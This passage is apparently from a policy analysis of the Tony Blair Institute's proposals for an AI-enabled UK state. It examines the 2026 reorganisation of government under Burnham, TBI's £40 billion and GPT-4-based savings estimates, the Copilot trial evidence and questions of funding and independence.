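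Andy Burnham broke up DSIT after he became prime minister in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) describes a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with an AI Taskforce and support from a prime ministerial adviser on AI. Ollie Ilott, a director general, leads the taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

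| Function | TBI's plan, May 2024 | Arrangement since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | Mission Control in No 10 | AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| AI adoption in departments | Mission Control and the chief secretary to the Treasury | Cabinet Office |
| Shared digital services | Mission Control, working with GDS | GDS, in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
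| Tests of advanced AI | AI Safety Institute, advising on procurement | AI Security Institute, in the Cabinet Office |

The AI Taskforce is closer to Mission Control than anything Starmer created, but Burnham moved digital services away from that model. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that, when he began the changes, it was unclear where GDS would go. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, concluded that responsibility for technology was now scattered across government and found experts divided on the result. To put an AI assistant on GOV.UK, for example, the taskforce will probably need help from a team that answers to another department's ministers.

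TBI made the case again in *Leading in the Age of AI: How to Build an AI-Enabled State*. According to its *Shaping policy & debate* page, the paper argues for a new model of government in which a stronger centre drives technological change across the state. The paper was probably among those TBI published on 21 September 2026. Koopman (2026), in *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*, reported that these called for an overhaul of government and a much larger system of independent AI testing. If that date is right, the paper came out two months after Burnham's changes and could not have inspired them.

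### Did TBI influence these decisions?

Some of the similarities have little to do with TBI. DSIT and the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute, both existed before Blair and Hague commented on them. On 13 June 2023 Macon-Cooney and colleagues recommended that the taskforce's head report directly to the prime minister. Five days later the government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair, reporting to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The report almost certainly came too late to influence this decision, although TBI may have made the same suggestion in private.

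The AI Safety Institute is a more plausible case, because Sunak announced it four months after TBI proposed Sentinel and the two had similar tasks. But the taskforce was already working on AI safety, and many researchers were calling for better tests of advanced models.

There is less reason to credit TBI with Burnham's AI Taskforce. He created it two years after the Mission Control proposal and cancelled the national digital ID that TBI supported. The Cabinet Office explained the changes by citing growth, devolution and the urgency of AI adoption, and did not mention TBI. The Treasury has used TBI as an adviser, which shows that TBI had access to government but not that ministers adopted these plans because of it.

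### The case against a stronger centre

Departments usually know their services better than No 10 does. A central team may choose a tool that fits its strategy but makes a caseworker's job harder, and the department's minister would still have to defend the results in Parliament. In local government, voters elect councillors to run services, but they cannot vote out a chief executive in Downing Street whose software delays social care.

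Reforms that rely on the prime minister's support can also end when that prime minister leaves office. Starmer's digital centre lasted two years and his national digital ID less than one. Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach* (2026) argued that the new centre would need a firmly established purpose to outlast the current government.

TBI replies that the centre would provide common foundations and let departments decide how to use them. Iosad and colleagues wrote that they did not intend their shared platforms to be fully centralised, and that departments could build, buy or adapt their own tools. In January 2026 TBI also said it wanted to give professionals more power in place of "rigid command from the centre".

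This is a good answer on technical standards, since departments cannot exchange data reliably if each chooses its own format. It is weaker on authority, because Iosad and colleagues did not explain who would answer to Parliament if a shared tool failed in several departments at once. They wanted a named official to be accountable only for individual decisions. Yet the same 2024 plan would make departments open their data and systems to one another under a "Bezos mandate", named after a rule at Amazon, and would use the Treasury to press them to adopt AI.

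IPPR, a progressive think tank, puts more weight on expertise outside Whitehall and recommends placing AI specialists in schools, hospitals and local government. The government could do this and also set common standards from the centre. But it already struggles to recruit AI specialists, and hiring them for a team in Downing Street leaves fewer for hospitals and councils.

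## Do the promised savings hold up, and is the Institute's advice independent?

TBI justifies the cost of its proposals by the money and time that AI could save. It has published three main estimates:

| Published | Workers covered | Headline estimate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | UK public sector, except local government | £40 billion a year, or £200 billion over five years |
| July 2024 | Whole UK public sector | A fifth of staff time, and £37 billion a year after costs if government cuts posts |
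| 2025 | Councils in England and Wales | Time worth up to £8 billion a year |

The July 2024 estimate already includes council staff, so the £8 billion is not an additional saving. All three figures are TBI's estimates of what public bodies could save if they adopted AI widely, not forecasts of what they will save under present plans.

### The £40 billion estimate

For the May 2024 figure, Iosad and colleagues started from work by the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) and did not assess any tasks themselves. The CDDO had classed almost a third of civil-service tasks as routine and concluded in 2023 that government could automate them. According to the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), the CDDO had not examined whether this was feasible or what it would cost.

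The rest of the calculation is short:

1. Iosad and colleagues took the annual pay bill for the public sector outside local government, which was £176.2 billion in 2022–23.
2. They multiplied it by about a third, which gave a productivity gain of £58 billion a year.
3. They assumed that the gain would build up between 2025 and 2029, and adjusted for inflation. The total came to £199.7 billion, or an average of £40 billion a year.
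4. They put the cost of data, software, specialist staff and computing at £9.2 billion over the same five years.

The second step is the weakest. The original figure was for the civil service, but most of the pay bill goes to other workers, including nurses, doctors and soldiers. A third of tasks may also take up much less than a third of the working day. Iosad and colleagues describe the finding in three ways: AI could improve up to a third of public-sector tasks, replace at least a third of routine tasks, or automate about a third of all tasks. The differences matter because a tool that improves a task may save very little time.

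They also make a small error in presenting £40 billion as the gain after costs. On their own numbers, that is the gain before costs, and the net gain is about £38 billion. They left out the replacement of old IT systems, which might cost £10 billion over five years, because they expected it to pay for itself. Including it would roughly double the costs but still leave a return of about ten to one. The projected savings therefore depend almost entirely on the one-third figure.

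Outsiders cannot check that figure. In July 2024 someone made a freedom of information request for the correspondence behind it. The National Audit Office refused, arguing in its letter, *NAO report on AI use in government* (2024), that disclosure would make public bodies less willing to share information with it.

### How GPT-4 rated the tasks

Seven weeks after the first estimate came the Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), which used a more detailed method:

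1. TBI took 19,281 tasks from O*NET, an American database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations.
2. It asked GPT-4, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, to sort each task by features that affect whether AI could do it.
3. It gave GPT-4 the task again, together with this first assessment. GPT-4 then estimated what kind of AI tool could do the work, how much time the tool would save and whether it would be worth the cost.
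4. TBI used the Labour Force Survey to apply the results to British public-sector jobs, and converted the time into wages.
5. It assumed a pace at which public bodies would introduce AI, and deducted the cost of data systems, specialists, technology, training and redundancy payments.

TBI concluded that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of tasks and save a fifth of all staff time. The potential savings were large for secretaries and administrators but very small for ambulance staff and probation officers. TBI then excluded 2.3 million workers in short-staffed professions, such as doctors, nurses and care workers, because it expected them to use the time saved to work less unpaid overtime and provide better care. That reduced the estimated saving to a sixth of staff time, worth £41 billion a year, or £37 billion after running costs of about £4 billion.

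Government would save this money only by employing fewer people, with 1.15 million jobs cut over two parliaments, according to Dunton (2024) in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*. TBI said ministers could instead spend the money on more frontline staff. A less neutral companion paper promised "a smaller, lower-cost state", according to The Living Library's summary, *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State*.

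The use of GPT-4 drew a lot of ridicule. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, compared it to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. She argued that TBI could not turn a chatbot's output into evidence by asking for it in two different ways. PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Insitute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024) includes both her criticism and TBI's reply.

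TBI replied that it had written rules for GPT-4 and refined them on about 200 tasks by comparing the model's answers with expert assessments and published studies. It then applied the rules to the full database. TBI called this "training" the model, although written instructions do not change the model. The comparison was a real but limited safeguard, because it covered only about 1 per cent of the tasks. TBI had also used those tasks to improve the rules, so a good match on them is weak evidence that the rules worked on the rest.

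In one of its further checks, the Tony Blair Institute compared its results with a study of similar office work. It had estimated that AI would save management analysts 24.7 per cent of their time and project management specialists 19.5 per cent, both very close to the study's findings. This supports the estimates for people who write and analyse documents, but it is less useful for judging the estimates for teaching assistants or prison officers.

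The researcher Dallas Card wrote in *Credible Estimates and Open Science* that he would not have trusted human experts much more than GPT-4, because it is hard to judge from a one-line description whether AI can do a task. One O*NET task, for example, involves compiling data on drainage and the location of structures for environmental reports. Software probably does some of this already, and better AI would change the job rather than remove a fixed part of it. Card also found that TBI had not given enough detail for anyone else to repeat the analysis.

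TBI later used a database of 19,000 rated tasks, apparently the same one, to study a single council. UKAuthority's *Tony Blair Institute bangs drum for AI in local government* reported that AI could automate or improve at least 26 per cent of the council's tasks, saving a million hours a year worth £30 million. The national estimate of £8 billion is about 267 times as large, so it matters a great deal how typical that council was.

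### Two answers for the same five years

The May and July papers differ sharply on the first five years, although the long-run figures of £37 billion and £40 billion appear to support each other. In May, Iosad and colleagues expected gains of £200 billion. In July, the Tony Blair Institute expected a cumulative saving of £15 billion after costs, which implies about £35 billion before costs.

Part of the gap comes from inflation and from the professions that TBI set aside in July, but most comes from the speed of adoption. The July paper noted that a government IT project typically takes nearly four years, and that introducing AI across the whole public sector would be harder. It allowed two parliaments for the work. Dunton reported expected savings of £10 billion a year by the end of the first parliament, a quarter of the May headline figure. The July figures are much easier to believe, and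 TBI should have corrected the earlier ones.

### An illustration: from saved time to money

Suppose a department employs 1,000 people who cost £50,000 each, so that its pay bill is £50 million. AI could in principle save a fifth of their time, worth £10 million a year. The amount that the department can remove from its budget is:

*net saving = pay bill × share of time saved × adoption × (1 − checking) × cashable share − costs*

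"Adoption" is how much staff use AI, as a share of how much they could use it. "Checking" is the share of the saved time that they spend correcting its output. The "cashable share" is the share of the remaining time that leads to lower spending. The numbers below are invented.

| | Optimistic | Middle | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Checking | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Value of time left after checking | £8.1m | £4.5m | £2.0m |
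| Cashable share | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Cashable saving | £6.5m | £1.35m | £0.2m |
| Licences and training | £0.5m | £0.5m | £0.5m |
| **Net saving** | **£6.0m** | **£0.85m** | **−£0.3m** |

The AI is equally capable in all three cases. In the middle case, staff gain time worth £4.5 million, but the budget falls by less than £1 million. Staff may use the rest of the time well, perhaps by answering letters sooner, but that doesn't give the Treasury money to spend on anything else.

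TBI's £41 billion figure is close to the optimistic case. TBI assumes that public bodies use AI as fully as possible, and it counts about five-sixths of the saved time as cashable, even after setting aside the short-staffed professions.

### What the Copilot trials found

The best British evidence comes from trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes the largest trial. Two participating departments published their own evaluations: the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026).

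| Trial | Licences | Main evidence | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-government | 20,000 | 7,115 survey responses | 26 minutes a day |
| Business and Trade | 1,000 | 300 work diaries, plus interviews and observed tasks | Small savings on most tasks |
| Work and Pensions | 3,549 | Surveys of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes a day |

A fifth of a seven-and-a-half-hour day is 90 minutes, so even the best result is less than a third of TBI's estimate. The comparison is a little unfair to TBI, because its estimate covered every kind of AI, including sensors and robots, while Copilot is a single office tool. But TBI expected some of the largest gains in office work.

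The cross-government figure is probably too high. Participants estimated their own savings by choosing from a list of ranges, and only about a third of licence holders answered the survey. About a fifth of licence holders were not active in a typical month, but only 2 per cent of respondents had never used Copilot, so keen users were evidently more likely to reply. The Government Digital Service could not establish what people did with the time they saved.

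The Department for Business and Trade used a stricter measure, counting time as lost if someone did not use Copilot's output or did a task only because Copilot was available. Drafting and summarising still saved time, but scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot. Licence holders used Copilot for just over one action per working day. If use was similar in other departments, each action would have had to save more than 20 minutes to produce the cross-government result.

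The evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. But only six of those colleagues took part in the interviews, and the evaluators did not measure the department's output directly, so they could easily have missed a small improvement. Among users, 72 per cent were satisfied with the tool, and neurodiverse staff were especially positive.

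The Department for Work and Pensions produced the most useful estimate because it compared users with non-users and adjusted for differences such as grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI. But it did not allocate licences at random or survey staff before the trial, and it too relied on what staff reported. The trial also left out Jobcentres and other frontline services, where TBI hopes for some of the greatest changes.

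Users in this trial often spent the extra time on project work, planning or support for senior managers. These may be good uses, but they do not reduce the pay bill. Nineteen minutes is about 4 per cent of the working day, and a manager with 25 staff cannot easily cut one post just because each person has 19 minutes to spare.

All three trials took place between autumn 2024 and March 2025. The Government Digital Service said Copilot was built on large language models but did not name them. Partway through the cross-government trial, Microsoft added AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task, but the evaluators did not study them. Agents have since become far more capable and can complete long pieces of work with little help. The trials are therefore weak evidence of how much AI could save at most in late 2026. They are still a good guide to how hard it is to turn minutes saved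 here and there into lower spending, because better models do not remove that difficulty.

TBI's own May 2024 report includes an example of automation that did save money. The Department for Work and Pensions set up an "Intelligent Automation Garage" in 2017, and by 2024 its projects had processed more than 19 million transactions and saved over 2 million working hours and £54 million. They succeeded by automating whole repetitive jobs, such as compiling bundles of evidence. But £54 million over several years is far less than £58 billion a year.

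### What auditors and Parliament now want to know

The government has its own savings targets and expects digital transformation and AI to save £45 billion a year, according to Dunton (2026) in *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’*. That is more than either of TBI's national estimates, although it covers more than AI.

In early 2026 a House of Commons committee complained to the Cabinet Office that the government's digital roadmap gave little detail on how and when its projects would produce the expected gains. In May the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, asked for stronger evidence for claims about AI productivity. Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, reported the institute's warning that one estimate can influence decisions to spend billions and reshape the jobs of thousands of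 civil servants. TBI's one-third figure shows how this can happen. It began as an indicative calculation about the civil service and became a £200 billion claim about most of the public sector.

The National Audit Office has similarly advised organisations not to assume that AI productivity gains will become savings across the whole organisation, according to Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*. In July 2026 the Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key* added that departments would need to plan for AI's effect on staff numbers, roles and skills to gain the benefits.

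That report put public-sector employment at 6.2 million and staff costs at £260 billion. Two years earlier, TBI had used a baseline of nearly 6 million employees and a wage bill of £240 billion. Government has not begun to cut the workforce on the scale TBI described. The increase does not prove that AI has failed to save time, since public bodies may have hired for other reasons.

### Funding and commercial interests

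Faculty, the AI company that co-published the May 2024 report, had a commercial interest in the report's recommendations. Iosad and colleagues wanted departments to acquire thousands of AI tools and thought most of these would benefit from collaboration with private AI firms. Faculty was well placed to compete for that work. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, signed the report's foreword with Blair.

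Faculty is also the named source for some of the evidence, including the National Crime Agency result that TBI used in its argument about disability benefit claims. Another example is the claim that analysts at Verian, a research company, could review 20 interview transcripts a day with AI instead of three. Iosad and colleagues assumed that officials reading responses to public consultations would speed up by the same amount, saving about £65 million of the £80 million that government spends on consultations each year. The two jobs are similar, but officials may have to show a court that they considered the responses properly. TBI was open about the partnership, but results from a company that sells AI deserve less weight than an independent evaluation.

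TBI's funding has attracted more criticism. *Tony Blair Institute comes under scrutiny for AI study*, an article on Consultancy.uk, reported a claim by Aaron Bastani of Novara Media, a left-wing news outlet, that Larry Ellison, the executive chair of Oracle, was the Institute's largest donor and had given it more than $100 million. Bastani is a critic and made the claim on social media, so TBI's accounts would be a better source for the amount.

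Oracle sells cloud computing and runs data centres, so it would probably gain from a large increase in government use of AI. In the May 2024 report, Iosad and colleagues estimated the public sector's computing costs for AI at £4.7 billion over five years, and named Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon as possible suppliers. They did not favour Oracle. They wanted government to negotiate lower prices, and departments to choose their own supplier so that the companies would compete. The potential conflict of interest is over how much government should spend on AI overall, which affects all four companies.

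The Institute's independence became more important as it gained access to ministers. The Guardian reported on 25 February 2026 that the Treasury had engaged the Institute as well as technology firms. On 1 June, Blair rejected the accusation of undue influence and denied that the Institute had been "bought off by tech bros".

Ellison's donations don't show whether TBI's arguments are right. The £40 billion estimate would be just as weak if a charity with no link to technology had paid for it. Large estimates are also common among people with no obvious reason to please Oracle. The government's own target is higher than TBI's estimate, and IPPR, which has criticised parts of the government's approach to AI, put the possible benefit of generative AI in public-sector jobs at £24 billion a year.

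TBI's funding matters more where readers have to take its judgement on trust. They can find the problem in the £40 billion estimate themselves, because the report gives the pay bill and the source of the one-third figure, but they cannot check the 19,281 ratings behind the July estimate. Card argued that researchers who use a language model in this way should publish its intermediate results as well as the method. For TBI, that would mean releasing GPT-4's rating of each task so that people who do those jobs could point out its errors.
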